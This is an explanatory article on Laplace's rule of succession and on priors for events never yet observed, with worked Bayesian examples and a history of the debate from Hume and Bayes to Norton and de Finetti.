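# Laplace's rule of succession and priors for events that have never happened

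## Trials, priors and counting non-occurrences

The rule of succession is a formula for the probability that an event will happen on the next occasion, given how often it happened on earlier ones. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published it in the eighteenth century. If the event happened on r of n occasions, the rule puts the probability that it will happen on the next one at (r+1)/(n+2). Philosophers and statisticians have argued about the rule ever since, and much of the argument is about what probability to assign when an event has had n chances to happen and never has.

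Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives everyday examples, such as a surgical record that is perfect so far, a vaccine trial with no major side effects, and an airline that has never had a fatality. Forecasters face the same problem with unprecedented events. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts from Laplace's rule to estimate when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

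### Why the observed frequency fails

The obvious estimate is the observed frequency, r/n. It works well with plenty of data. Someone who has drawn 100 marbles from a bag, 70 of them green, can reasonably put the chance of green on the next draw at about 70%.

After three draws and no green marble, though, the observed frequency is 0/3, or zero. An estimate of zero means certainty that the next marble will not be green, which three draws cannot justify. If a quarter of the marbles were green, three draws would still produce no green marble with probability (3/4)³, or about 42%. If half were green, the probability would be 1/8. Neyman (2020), in *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule of succession*, points out that the observed frequency would also be misleading after a single green draw, because it would be 100% even though one draw cannot establish that the whole bag is green.

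More data reduces the error but does not quite remove it. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, object that using the observed frequency as the probability gives certainty after any unbroken run, however short or long, and conclude that the method must be flawed.

### Chance, prior and update

A trial is one occasion on which the event could happen, such as one draw from the bag. In the standard set-up, which Zabell (1989) lays out in *The Rule of Succession*, each trial has two possible outcomes, "success" and "failure". A success is a trial on which the event happens, even if the event is bad, such as a plane crash.

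The set-up assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. For the bag, this chance is the fraction of green marbles, provided that whoever draws a marble puts it back and shakes the bag. The set-up also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that for a given fraction, no draw affects another.

The prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing the trials. Suppose a supplier fills bags using one of two recipes, 10% green or 50% green, and tosses a fair coin to choose between them. A buyer who knows this should give each recipe a probability of 1/2 before any draw.

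The buyer then uses Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities after the draws. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) gives the theorem as P(G | E) = P(E | G) × P(G) / P(E), where G is a hypothesis and E the evidence. If three draws produce no green marble, the probability of that result is 0.9³ = 0.729 under the 10% recipe and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the 50% recipe. The two recipes started out equally probable, so their new probabilities are in the ratio 0.729 to 0.125, or about 85% and 15%.

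The buyer usually wants the predictive probability, which is the probability that the next trial has a given outcome, given the trials so far. It is an average over the possible chances, weighted by how probable each now is. Here that is 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 16%. It was 30% before the draws, so three misses have roughly halved it but left it well above zero.

The 16% also depends on the coin. If the supplier used the 50% recipe for nine bags in ten, the probability that the next draw is green would be 34% after the same three draws.

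### The beta prior and its virtual counts

In most real cases the chance could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior has to be a curve over that whole range, higher where the chance is more likely to lie. The usual choice is the beta distribution. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape, and its height at a chance p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). When a = b = 1 the curve is flat, so every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Statisticians call this the uniform prior.

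The attraction of the beta family is that updating turns into addition. Start with a and b, observe r successes in n trials, and Bayes' theorem returns another beta distribution, with a + r in place of a and b + n − r in place of b. So the two numbers behave like counts of trials that took place before the real ones, a virtual successes and b virtual failures. The predictive probability of a success on the next trial is

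(a + r) / (a + b + n),

which is just the share of successes among all trials, virtual and real.

Laplace's rule adds one virtual success and one virtual failure to the real trials, so it is the case a = b = 1 of the general formula (a + r)/(a + b + n). After ten trials without an occurrence, n = 10 and r = 0, and the probability of an occurrence on the next trial is (1 + 0)/(1 + 1 + 10) = 1/12, a little over 8%. After three such trials it would be 1/5. With a = b = 0 the formula reduces to the observed frequency, r/n, so using the observed frequency also means choosing a number of virtual trials, namely zero.

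The larger a + b is, the less new data moves the estimate. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, uses the example of a fictional candidate whose support averaged about 45% over thirty past polls. The chapter represents those polls with a prior of a = 45 and b = 55. In a new poll, 30 of 50 voters, or 60%, support the candidate. The updated estimate is (45 + 30)/(100 + 50) = 50%, which is closer to the old average than to the new result because the prior counts as 100 voters and the new poll has only 50.

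Virtual counts need not be whole numbers, and for rare events they can be tiny. Winkler and his co-authors estimate the risk of a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused such a reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. As an illustration, they set the prior mean at the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and put 95% probability on the new risk being below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96, which is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 earlier patients. After the 167 real patients, the predictive probability that the next patient has a serious reaction is 0.022%.

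Laplace's rule applied to the same patients gives 1/169, or 0.59%. That is about 27 times higher and nearly four times the old agent's risk, which is an odd conclusion to draw from 167 patients without a reaction. The problem is the flat prior, which puts half its weight on chances of a reaction above 50%. No radiologist thought that the new agent would harm most of the people who received it.

Priors matter more here than in ordinary estimation because, when r is zero, the numerator of the formula is just a, which comes from the prior. The real trials affect only the denominator.

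| Virtual successes and failures | Before any trial | After 10 non-occurrences | After 100 non-occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 and 99 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The middle row is a prior that the British statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended. Like the uniform prior, it is supposed to express ignorance about the chance, yet in a run of non-occurrences the two differ by a factor of nearly two, however long the run. With 70 successes in 100 trials, by contrast, both give about 70%. Martin and colleagues take the disagreement over non-occurrences as grounds for doubting both priors. The bottom row starts fifty times lower than the middle one but is nearly equal to it after 100 trials. Once n is much larger than a + b, the answer is close to a/n, so it still depends on a but hardly at all on b.

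### Longer stretches

People often want to know about more than the next trial, such as whether the airline will go another ten years without a fatality. Multiplying the probability for one year by itself ten times gives the wrong answer, because the true rate is uncertain. *Uncertainty in a probability* (Cook, 2016) illustrates this with a treatment that worked in 7 of 10 patients. If the true rate were known to be 0.7, the chance that the treatment works in both of the next two patients would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Since the rate isn't known, a success in the first patient is evidence for a higher rate, and so raises the probability of a success in the second.

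The way round this is to update after every step. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had ten years without an earthquake. Under the uniform prior, the coming year is quiet with probability 11/12. If it is quiet, the record stands at eleven years, and the year after gets 12/13. Ten years of this make the product

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21,

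or about 52%, since each denominator cancels against the next numerator. Multiplying 11/12 by itself ten times would have given only 42%. In general, with a = b = 1 and n non-occurrences so far, the probability of no occurrence in m further trials is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Zabell states the same result in terms of N, the total number of past and future trials. The probability that the run lasts through all N trials is (n + 1)/(N + 1).

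Setting m equal to n + 1 makes the probability exactly one half. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson turns this into the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted X years should last roughly another X. He applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003. After 19 years without a collapse, the rule gives a 1/21 chance of collapse in the next year and an even chance within twenty. Applied in 2003, it would have given a 50% chance of collapse in the first year. These numbers are plainly too high, which Davidson attributes to the uniform prior leaving out what everyone already knew when the tower opened.

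As m grows, the formula's probability that the event will not occur in the next m trials approaches zero. After ten trials without the event, the probability of another 1,089 without it is 1%. The formula therefore makes the event practically certain to happen eventually, however long it has been absent. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) remarks that experimental scientists with a long run of successes would balk at this.

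### Runs of successes and runs of failures

Much of the older literature is about events that have always happened, especially the sunrise, while the question here is about events that never have. The two problems are mathematically the same. Ten sunrises in ten mornings count as ten successes if the event is "the sun rises", and as ten failures if it is "the sun does not rise". The rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12 for a sunrise tomorrow under the first description and 1/12 for no sunrise under the second, and these add up to 1. Any result about an unbroken run of successes also applies to an unbroken run of failures, and vice versa, as long as a and b are swapped too.

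When a = b = 1, swapping a and b leaves the prior unchanged. This symmetry deserves some suspicion, because it gives "the tower stands" and "the tower collapses" equal probability before the first trial. That may be fair for a marble that is either green or black, but it is a strong assumption for most events that people worry about.

### Three choices made before the counting

Any result from these formulas depends on three choices: the prior, the list of possible outcomes, and what counts as a trial. The contrast agent example shows how much the prior can change the answer, but the list of outcomes and the definition of a trial are easier to overlook.

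The list of possible outcomes matters because the uniform prior spreads its weight over everything on it. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014) gives Laplace's rule for M possible outcomes, in which an outcome that has occurred r times in n trials has probability (r + 1)/(n + M) on the next trial. After ten throws of an unfamiliar die without a six, the probability of a six on the next throw is 1/12 if the list is "six" and "not six", but 1/16 if it is the six faces. The six faces are the natural list for a die, but a naturalist collecting beetles in an unexplored forest has no such list to start from.

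Sevilla and Erdil illustrate how the choice of trial matters with two seismologists who consider the same ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets the 11/21 worked out above. They use the same data and rule but disagree because a flat prior over the chance per decade is a different assumption from a flat prior over the chance per year. Before seeing any data, the first seismologist assigned a chance of 1/2 to an earthquake in the first decade, and the second assigned 10/11.

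Sometimes no choice of trial unit works, because the chance changes over time. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old example in which each year of a person's life is a trial. Laplace's rule then gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year, and an eighty-year-old an 81/82 chance.

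## The sunrise problem and Laplace's derivation, 1739 to 1814

The Scottish philosopher David Hume brought the sunrise into the debate as an example of something too certain to be called probable. In *Of the probability of chances*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he objected to dividing all reasoning into knowledge and probability. He wrote that anyone who said the sun will only probably rise tomorrow would sound ridiculous, although experience is our only assurance that it will. He therefore put a third category between the two, "proofs", for arguments from experience that leave no doubt.

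Hume came back to the example in *Of Probability*, a section of the *Enquiry* of 1748. He contrasted fire, which has always burned, with rhubarb, which has not always worked as a purge. After uniform results, people expect the same again with full assurance, but after mixed results they expect each outcome in proportion to how often it has occurred. This is close to using the observed frequency as the probability, including the certainty after an unbroken run. Hume offered it as a description of how the mind works, and challenged philosophers to account for it.

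### Bayes's table

Thomas Bayes, an English minister, supplied the mathematics for a reply in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*. After Bayes died in 1761, his friend Richard Price, a minister and philosopher, found the essay among Bayes's papers and sent it to the Royal Society, where it was read in December 1763.

Bayes had the main result much earlier. Zabell cites a notebook in which Bayes proved one of the essay's rules. The proof appears between entries dated July 1746 and December 1749. In 1749 the philosopher David Hartley reported that an "ingenious friend" had solved the problem, in wording very like Bayes's. Zabell suggests that Hume's challenge of 1748 prompted the work. That is possible, but Bayes could also have written the notebook proof in 1746 or 1747, before Hume's challenge.

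The problem was to find the probability that an event's chance of happening on a single trial lies between two given values, based on how many times it has happened and how many times it has failed to happen.

Bayes imagined a square table so level that a thrown ball is equally likely to stop in any two areas of the same size. Someone throws one ball and draws a line through the place where it stops, parallel to the left side of the table. They then throw a second ball n times and count a success each time it stops to the left of the line. The chance of success is the share of the table to the left of the line. Since the first ball was equally likely to stop anywhere, every value of that chance is equally likely, which is the uniform prior.

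A person who hears only the number of successes has to infer where the line is. For r successes in n trials, Bayes draws a curve whose height at each chance p is p^r × (1−p)^(n−r). The probability that the true chance lies between two values is the share of the area under the curve between them.

No throw of a ball sets the chance that the sun rises, so Bayes needed a reason to treat other events like the table. According to Price, Bayes at first assumed that all values of an unknown chance are equally likely. He later came to think that some readers would reject this, and moved his defence of it into a separate note. There he argued that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to expect any one number of successes in n trials rather than another. On the table, too, every number of successes from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n+1).

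This argument has the advantage of using the number of successes, which can be counted, rather than an unobservable chance. It still makes a strong assumption, that ten successes in ten trials are as probable as five. With a fair coin, five heads are 252 times as probable as ten.

### What Price calculated

Price wrote the essay's appendix, where the sunrise appears. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, credits him with roughly half of the essay, including all the numerical examples. Stigler argues that Price's unstated aim was to refute Hume's claim that uniform experience amounts to a proof against any miracle, by showing that such experience never gives complete certainty.

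Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who sees the sun, loses sight of it the first night, and has no idea whether it will come back. Its return gives the person one success in one trial. Price calculated the odds that the chance of a further return, p, is more than one half. After n returns without a failure, the height of Bayes's curve is p^n, and the fraction of the area under it to the left of p = 1/2 is (1/2)^(n+1). The odds are therefore 2^(n+1) − 1 to 1, or 3 to 1 after a single return.

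Laplace's rule instead gives the probability that the sun will rise next time, and the two sets of odds soon differ widely.

| Returns seen, with no failure | Price: odds that the chance of a return is above one half | Laplace: odds that the sun returns next time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 2,047 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 to 1 | 21 to 1 |

Price's odds grow so fast because "above one half" is an easy standard to meet. The same calculation for an airline with ten flights and no crash gives odds of 2,047 to 1 that the chance of a crash on each flight is below one half, but most people would want a much lower chance than that before boarding. The last column is the relevant one for a decision about the next trial.

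For a million returns, Price put the odds at 2^1,000,000 to 1. Zabell notes a small slip, since Price's own formula gives 2^1,000,001 − 1, a number with more than 300,000 digits. For the same case, Price also calculated a probability of about 53.5% that the true odds on a return are no better than 1,600,000 to 1, and about 51% that they are no worse than 1,400,000 to 1. Those odds are very long but finite, so Price's calculation contradicts Hume's claim that such arguments are entirely free from doubt.

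Price did not count the first sight of the sun as a trial, and he explained why by imagining a die with an unknown and possibly endless number of sides. Any side named before the first throw is extremely unlikely to come up. The first throw shows only that the die has the side that came up. The question of whether the die favours that side makes sense only from the second throw on. Stigler remarks that this kind of allowance for a hypothesis suggested by the data was unusual at the time.

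The restriction matters for events that have never happened, because Price's scheme applies the uniform prior to an outcome that someone has already seen, set against everything else that might occur. A particular outcome that nobody has seen is one of countless possibilities within that "everything else". On that reasoning, its probability should be far lower than the 1/(n+2) that Laplace's rule gives after n trials without it.

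Price also warned that the calculation assumes "a previous total ignorance of nature". Someone who has already found nature to be regular in general can reasonably have a strong expectation that a result will recur after seeing it in one or a few experiments.

### Buffon's doubling

The French naturalist Buffon published another answer in 1777. He took the world to be 6,000 years old and doubled the odds for each day after the first, which gave odds of 2^2,189,999 to 1 that the sun will return (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*).

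Buffon's essay, like Price's appendix, describes an ignorant man watching the sun rise, and Zabell accuses Buffon of copying the story from Price almost word for word. *Buffon, the certainty of sunrise, and the probabilistic reductio ad absurdum* casts some doubt on this by arguing that Buffon probably wrote the essay before 1764, the year Bayes's essay was printed.

Whatever its origin, the number is not an answer to Buffon's question. If each morning were the toss of a fair coin, a run of n sunrises would have a probability of 1/2^n, and the probability that the sun fails to rise tomorrow would still be one half after any run. The low probability of a long run is a good reason to doubt that mornings are like coin tosses, but it is not the probability that the sun fails to rise tomorrow. Laplace later wrote that Buffon had not known the right way to calculate the probability of future events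 from past ones.

The difference is large even for short runs. Buffon treated a probability of one in ten thousand as negligible in practice because it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die on a given day, a risk such men do not fear. The doubling rule brings the probability of no sunrise below that level after 14 returns, while Laplace's rule takes 9,998 sunrises, or about 27 years, to reach it.

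### Two derivations of the rule

Laplace published the rule in a 1774 memoir, apparently without knowing Bayes's essay. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the memoir the first widely read account of inverse probability, or reasoning from observed events back to their causes. Laplace considered an urn with infinitely many white and black tickets in an unknown ratio, although the same formula turned out to hold for a finite urn.

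Suppose that r of n trials were successes, and let p be the unknown chance of success. The uniform prior has height 1 for every p between 0 and 1. For a given p, any particular sequence of r successes and n − r failures has probability p^r (1−p)^(n−r). By Bayes' theorem, the height of the curve after the trials is

p^r (1−p)^(n−r) / ∫ p^r (1−p)^(n−r) dp,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and makes the total area equal to 1. The predictive probability of a success is the average of p under this curve. Multiplying by p and integrating gives

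∫ p^(r+1) (1−p)^(n−r) dp / ∫ p^r (1−p)^(n−r) dp.

Both integrals have the form ∫ p^j (1−p)^k dp. Integration by parts turns this into k/(j+1) times ∫ p^(j+1) (1−p)^(k−1) dp, which has one factor of (1−p) fewer. Repeating the step until none is left gives

∫ p^j (1−p)^k dp = j! k! / (j+k+1)!,

where j! means 1 × 2 × … × j, and 0! is 1. The upper integral is therefore (r+1)! (n−r)! / (n+2)! and the lower one is r! (n−r)! / (n+1)!. Dividing the first by the second cancels almost everything and leaves

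(r+1) / (n+2).

Bayes's table gives the same result without calculus. The first ball and n further throws mark n + 1 stopping places, which leave n + 2 gaps where the next ball can stop, counting the two outer ones. All the throws are alike, so the next ball is equally likely to come anywhere in the left-to-right order, and each gap has probability 1/(n+2). If r of the n throws stopped to the left of the line, r + 1 of the gaps are on that side, so the probability of a success is (r+1)/(n+2).

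With no successes so far, the first ball is the leftmost, so the next throw succeeds only if it lands to the left of every earlier ball. After three failures, the four balls leave five equally likely gaps, so the probability of success is 1/5. The gaps are equally likely only for someone who does not know their widths. Someone who could see the table would give wider gaps a higher probability.

This second derivation also shows where the prior enters. The argument works even if the balls tend to stop near the middle of the table, as long as the first ball, which sets the line, behaves like the others. For a real event, no such throw set the chance, so the formula depends on Bayes's argument that complete ignorance of the chance is equivalent to such a throw.

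### Laplace's bet and the sentence after it

Laplace presented the rule to a general audience in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), after a simpler example. An urn holds two balls, each white or black, and two draws, with the ball put back each time, have both produced white. Either both balls are white or only one is. Laplace gives these two cases equal prior probability, so after the draws their probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5, and the next draw is white with probability 9/10. The answer depends on this prior. If someone had tossed a coin to choose the colour of each ball, a mixed pair would have been twice as likely as two whites before the draws, and the answer would be 5/6.

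Laplace dates the beginning of history to 5,000 years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and supposes that the sun has risen every day since. The rule then gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it will rise tomorrow.

Laplace immediately adds that the odds are incomparably greater for a person who knows from the phenomena as a whole the principle that governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it. In the standard English translation, Laplace's regulating principle becomes a "principal regulator". Zabell objects that this makes it sound as if Laplace meant God.

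With this sentence, Laplace limits the calculation to someone who knows only how many times the sun has risen. An astronomer knows more, and Laplace gives no figure for the astronomer's odds. Near the end of the essay, in a passage that Zabell quotes, Laplace says it is almost always impossible to calculate the probability of conclusions reached by reasoning from such wider knowledge, even when they leave no reasonable doubt.

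The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's theory in England, wrote in 1847 that the rule's probabilities are minimum values, which other knowledge may raise. This is true of the sunrise, but in other cases such knowledge can lower the probability. For example, the rule gives an eighty-year-old an 81/82 chance of living another year, and knowing about human ageing lowers that figure.

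Many later writers quoted the bet without the qualification. In a 1968 textbook, the probability theorist William Feller repeated the story that Laplace was ready to bet at these odds, and joked that another century of regular sunrises should have improved them. Feller did add that finding out what Laplace had meant would take historical study. The qualification answers the joke, since Laplace plainly did not think an informed person should accept odds of 1,826,214 to 1.

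Laplace's sentence does not address objections to the odds for an observer who knows nothing about the sun. Before the first day, the uniform prior gives a probability of only 1 in 1,826,214 that the sun will rise on all 1,826,213 days, the same as the probability that it will rise on exactly half a million of them. Even after the full run, the rule gives an even chance that the sun will fail to rise at least once in the next 5,000 years. Such an observer might well give more weight to the possibility that the sun always rises, and Laplace's sentence gives no reason why that would be wrong.

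Zabell also objects that the order of events makes no difference in the formula. It gives "the sun rises tomorrow but not the day after" the same probability as "the sun does not rise tomorrow but does the day after". Most people would call the second far less likely, because a sun that has gone out will probably stay out. A defender of Laplace could reply that the ignorant observer does not know this, but then the odds apply only to someone who does not know even how lights go out, and hardly anyone is that ignorant.

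## The finite urn and the critics of the rule, from 1799 onwards

Laplace's derivation uses an urn with infinitely many tickets, which is an odd model for most real collections. The number of ravens, for instance, is finite, and a naturalist who tags each bird after noting its colour never counts the same one twice. In 1799 two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, worked out the rule for a finite urn. Charles Terrot, a bishop in Edinburgh, published the same result in 1853, as did the English philosopher C. D. Broad in 1918.

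### An urn with a fixed number of balls

An urn holds N balls, each black or white, and every number of black balls from 0 to N is equally probable. Someone draws m balls at random without putting any back, and all of them are black. The problem is to find the probability that the next ball is black too.

Suppose there are four balls, and the first two draws are black.

| Black balls in the urn | Probability before the draws | Probability of drawing two blacks | Probability after two blacks | Probability that the next is black |
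|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1 | 6/10 | 1 |

With three black balls, for example, the first draw is black with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 2/3, so both are black with probability 1/2. The third column sums to 5/3, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fourth column. The next ball is therefore black with probability 3/10 × 1/2 + 6/10 × 1 = 3/4. Laplace's rule gives the same answer after two successes in two trials.

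An urn of four thousand balls would also give 3/4. For any urn, the third column adds up to (N+1)/(m+1), as Zabell proves by induction. Each row starts with probability 1/(N+1), so the probability that the first m draws are all black is

1/(N+1) × (N+1)/(m+1) = 1/(m+1),

and N has dropped out. For m + 1 draws the probability is 1/(m+2). Dividing this by 1/(m+1) gives (m+1)/(m+2) for the next ball, whatever the size of the urn. The Victorian historian of probability Isaac Todhunter found the agreement with Laplace's infinite urn remarkable, though it follows from the fact that the two set-ups give every sequence of colours the same probability.

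The same method gives the probability that all N balls are black. Before any draw it is 1/(N+1), and dividing by the probability of the m black draws gives

(m+1)/(N+1).

For the small urn this is 3/5, which matches the 6/10 in the table.

This second result depends heavily on N. Suppose a buyer tests 100 parts from a batch of 10,000 and finds no defect. The next part is sound with probability 101/102, or about 99%, but the whole batch is sound with probability 101/10,001, or about 1%. The tests have made a perfect batch 101 times as probable, but it is still improbable because its prior probability was only 1/10,001.

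### De Morgan's minimum

De Morgan accepted this consequence. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes his example at length. In it, 100 instances have been examined, all alike, and 1,000 remain. The odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining instances being like the first 100, so the probability that they are is about 9%. De Morgan admitted that this went against everyone's notions, but held that it was as rational as any other result of the theory.

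His explanation was that nobody reasons from repetition alone. People already believe that uniform laws govern nature, and this belief can make one instance as convincing as many would be without it. A chemist who has measured the boiling point of a new pure liquid only once expects the next sample to boil at the same temperature. He therefore called the rule's probabilities minimum values.

In 1838 he had gone further and denied that any finite experience could make it at all probable that the future will always match the past. Critics found this hard to take seriously. In his 1921 treatise on probability, the economist John Maynard Keynes cited a German philosopher's calculation that, after 5,000 years of sunrises, the probability that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years is no more than 2/3. Zabell recalculates this as 0.56. Harold Jeffreys complained that such low confidence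 did not match his own state of belief "or anybody else's".

De Morgan could answer that knowledge of astronomy explains the gap between 0.56 and what people believe. But other knowledge does not always raise the probability, even in an urn. Someone who knows that the four-ball urn started with exactly two black balls will, after two blacks are drawn, give a third black a probability of zero, which is below the supposed minimum of 3/4. Later writers preferred to change the prior so that a law starts with a reasonable probability of being true.

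### Boole's other urn

In 1854 the English mathematician George Boole objected that the prior was arbitrary. The rule assumes that every number of black balls is equally probable, but Boole pointed out that one could just as well assume that every assignment of colours to the individual balls is equally probable.

With four balls there are 16 such assignments. After two black draws, the two remaining balls have four equally probable colourings, and the next ball drawn is black with probability 1/2. The probability would still be 1/2 after a thousand black draws from a larger urn, so under this prior past draws do not affect expectation. Both priors spread probability evenly over cases about which nothing is known, but only the other one leads to Laplace's rule. Boole concluded that when a hypothesis fills a gap in the data, the answer varies with the hypothesis, and that probability theory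 does not determine which hypothesis to choose.

A defender of Laplace can reply that Boole's prior contains much hidden information. It treats the colour of each ball as the result of a separate toss of a fair coin. For an urn of 1,000 balls, it gives a probability of about 95% that between 469 and 531 are black, so it does not represent ignorance. It also assumes that the balls already drawn give no information about the others, so anyone who expects to learn from experience has a reason to reject it.

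That seems a good answer to Boole's particular example, but it does not single out Laplace's prior, because many other priors also allow learning. According to Zabell, supporters of this kind of probability eventually stopped looking for a unique correct prior. He favours the view that alternatives are equally probable when someone judges them to be so, and that no rule of logic can supply that judgement.

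### Keynes and the probability of one half

Before any trial, Laplace's rule gives every event a probability of 1/2. The logician William Stanley Jevons, a student of De Morgan's, defended this kind of assignment with a made-up word. He argued that a person who has no idea what "platythliptic" means should give a probability of 1/2 to the statement that a platythliptic coefficient is positive. Keynes replied that such a person still knows what "coefficient" and "positive" mean, and asked whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of 1/2 for people who know no Arabic.

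Answering yes leads to a contradiction. If "it is raining" has a probability of 1/2, then "it is raining and cold" and "it is raining and not cold" cannot both have a probability of 1/2, because their probabilities must add up to that of "it is raining".

The German physiologist Johannes von Kries had already suggested a solution in 1886. He held that equal probabilities require some knowledge about the alternatives that bears equally on each of them, as it does with the faces of a well-made die. Zabell argues that this was Laplace's real position, since Laplace wrote that probability relates partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. The urn meets this condition if, for example, the person who filled it chose the number of black balls by lottery. But the condition helps much less with an event that has never happened, because we seldom have comparable knowledge that makes all its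 possible chances equally probable.

Keynes also wrote that the rule fails even for balls drawn from an urn if their number is finite. This is true if each ball is put back after it is drawn. In Laplace's example of an urn with two balls, the probability that the next ball is white after two white draws is 9/10, while the rule gives 3/4. But if the balls are not put back, the rule holds exactly, as Prevost and L'Huilier had proved more than a century before Keynes.

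### Is nature like an urn?

Prevost and L'Huilier doubted that such calculations should be applied to sunrises. The French philosopher Condorcet had claimed that we expect the sun to rise tomorrow for the same kind of reason that we expect not to draw the one black ball among ten million white ones. They answered in an essay accompanying their paper that the expectation of sunrise is an instinct, which a child or an animal has without calculating. They held that a calculated probability can be added to this instinct but is different from it.

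The English logician John Venn pressed the point much harder. His 1866 book, which gave the rule of succession its name, was largely a response to De Morgan. In one of De Morgan's examples, a man on a riverbank has seen ten ships go by, all with flags, and should put the odds at 11 to 1 that the next ship will carry one. Venn asked why the man should count flags in general and not flags of a certain size or shape. Ten ships with flags may include only three with red flags, and the rule doesn't specify which count to use.

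Venn also thought it obvious that events do not in fact recur as often as the rule predicts. They do in one kind of case, however. If someone fills a great many urns so that every possible number of black balls is equally common, the next draw will be black in about 11 out of 12 of the urns whose first ten draws are all black. Outside such cases Venn seems to be right, as the rule's forecast for the Gherkin suggests.

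His third complaint was that an event's past occurrence sometimes counts against its happening again, most plainly in the case of human age. De Morgan's talk of minimum values does not cover such cases.

### The ten-year-old and the eighty-year-old

If each year of life counts as a trial, the rule gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of surviving the coming year and an eighty-year-old an 81/82 chance. By this calculation, the child's risk of dying that year is nearly seven times the eighty-year-old's.

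American life tables show how wrong this is. They give a 20-year-old man a 99.9% chance of surviving the year, while the rule gives him 95.5%. They give a 100-year-old woman a chance of about 70%, while the rule gives her 99%.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* attributes the failure to previous knowledge and a lack of independence. Previous knowledge explains part of it, since everybody knows that most children survive from one year to the next. A prior with more virtual successes would correct the figure for the young.

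However, no prior could correct the figure for the old as long as each person is assumed to have a single, fixed chance of surviving a year. Every year survived is then evidence that this chance is high, so the estimate can stay level or rise with age but never fall. Correcting it requires dropping the assumption that the chance is the same on every trial. Death has never happened to the person whose survival is being estimated, yet it becomes more likely in the next year as the run of years without it grows. A forecaster who applies the rule to an ageing bridge or dam may be making the same mistake.

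### Norton's charge

The philosopher John Norton has generalised these complaints. He holds that no rule of inductive reasoning is valid everywhere, and that facts about the case at hand must justify each inference, including any use of probabilities. Without such facts, he argues, a precise probability is an artefact of a logic that does not suit the problem.

The rule can go wrong when plenty is known about the events but the facts contradict the urn model, as with sunrises. The earth's rotation links all sunrises, so they will either continue together or, after some cosmic catastrophe, stop together, unlike separate draws from an urn.

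The other way is to know only that something has succeeded n times. Norton thinks we then cannot say whether it will succeed again. A uniform prior looks neutral but implies definite claims, such as a 99% probability that the chance of success is below 99%. Considering all possible priors at once does not help either. However long the run, some of them give a probability near zero for the next success and others give one near 1, so the observer learns nothing.

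Norton accepts the rule where the facts support it. His example is an urn of biased coins in which every bias is equally common. If someone picks a coin at random and tosses it many times, always getting heads, Laplace's rule gives the correct odds for the next toss.

This brings him closer to the rule's defenders than his language suggests. The statistician R. A. Fisher observed that the rule follows mathematically from its assumptions, so one can fault an application only by showing that the case does not meet them. *Laplace Was Right!*, by the statistician William Briggs, defends the finite version similarly. On this account, Laplace's formula correctly answers a different question from the one about the sun, and the mistake is applying its premises to sunrises.

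The two sides still disagree about what to do when there is little evidence. Someone who must decide whether to insure against an unprecedented accident gets little help from "we cannot say", and will act as if some probability were correct. Norton objects that putting this probability into a formula does not make it any better founded. The objection is strongest against Laplace's rule as a default, and much weaker against a prior based on comparable cases, such as the old contrast agent's record, because there the analyst can point to the facts that support the numbers.

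Random sampling can also supply some of the facts that Norton asks for. If the buyer mixes the 10,000 parts and draws 100 without looking, the batch behaves like an urn, and the buyer has to defend only the prior over the number of defects. Ravens are harder to sample at random, as Broad saw, because people see only the ones in their own neighbourhood. Years cannot be sampled at random at all. The observed years are always the earliest ones, and treating them as representative of the rest is a further assumption about the world.

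## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem, from the 1920s

Anyone who treats the years so far as a fair sample of all years assumes, among other things, that the order of the years makes no difference. In 1924 the Cambridge logician William Ernest Johnson made this assumption explicit in his permutation postulate, under which all sequences with the same numbers of successes and failures are equally probable. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at the same idea independently a few years later and built a theory of induction on it.

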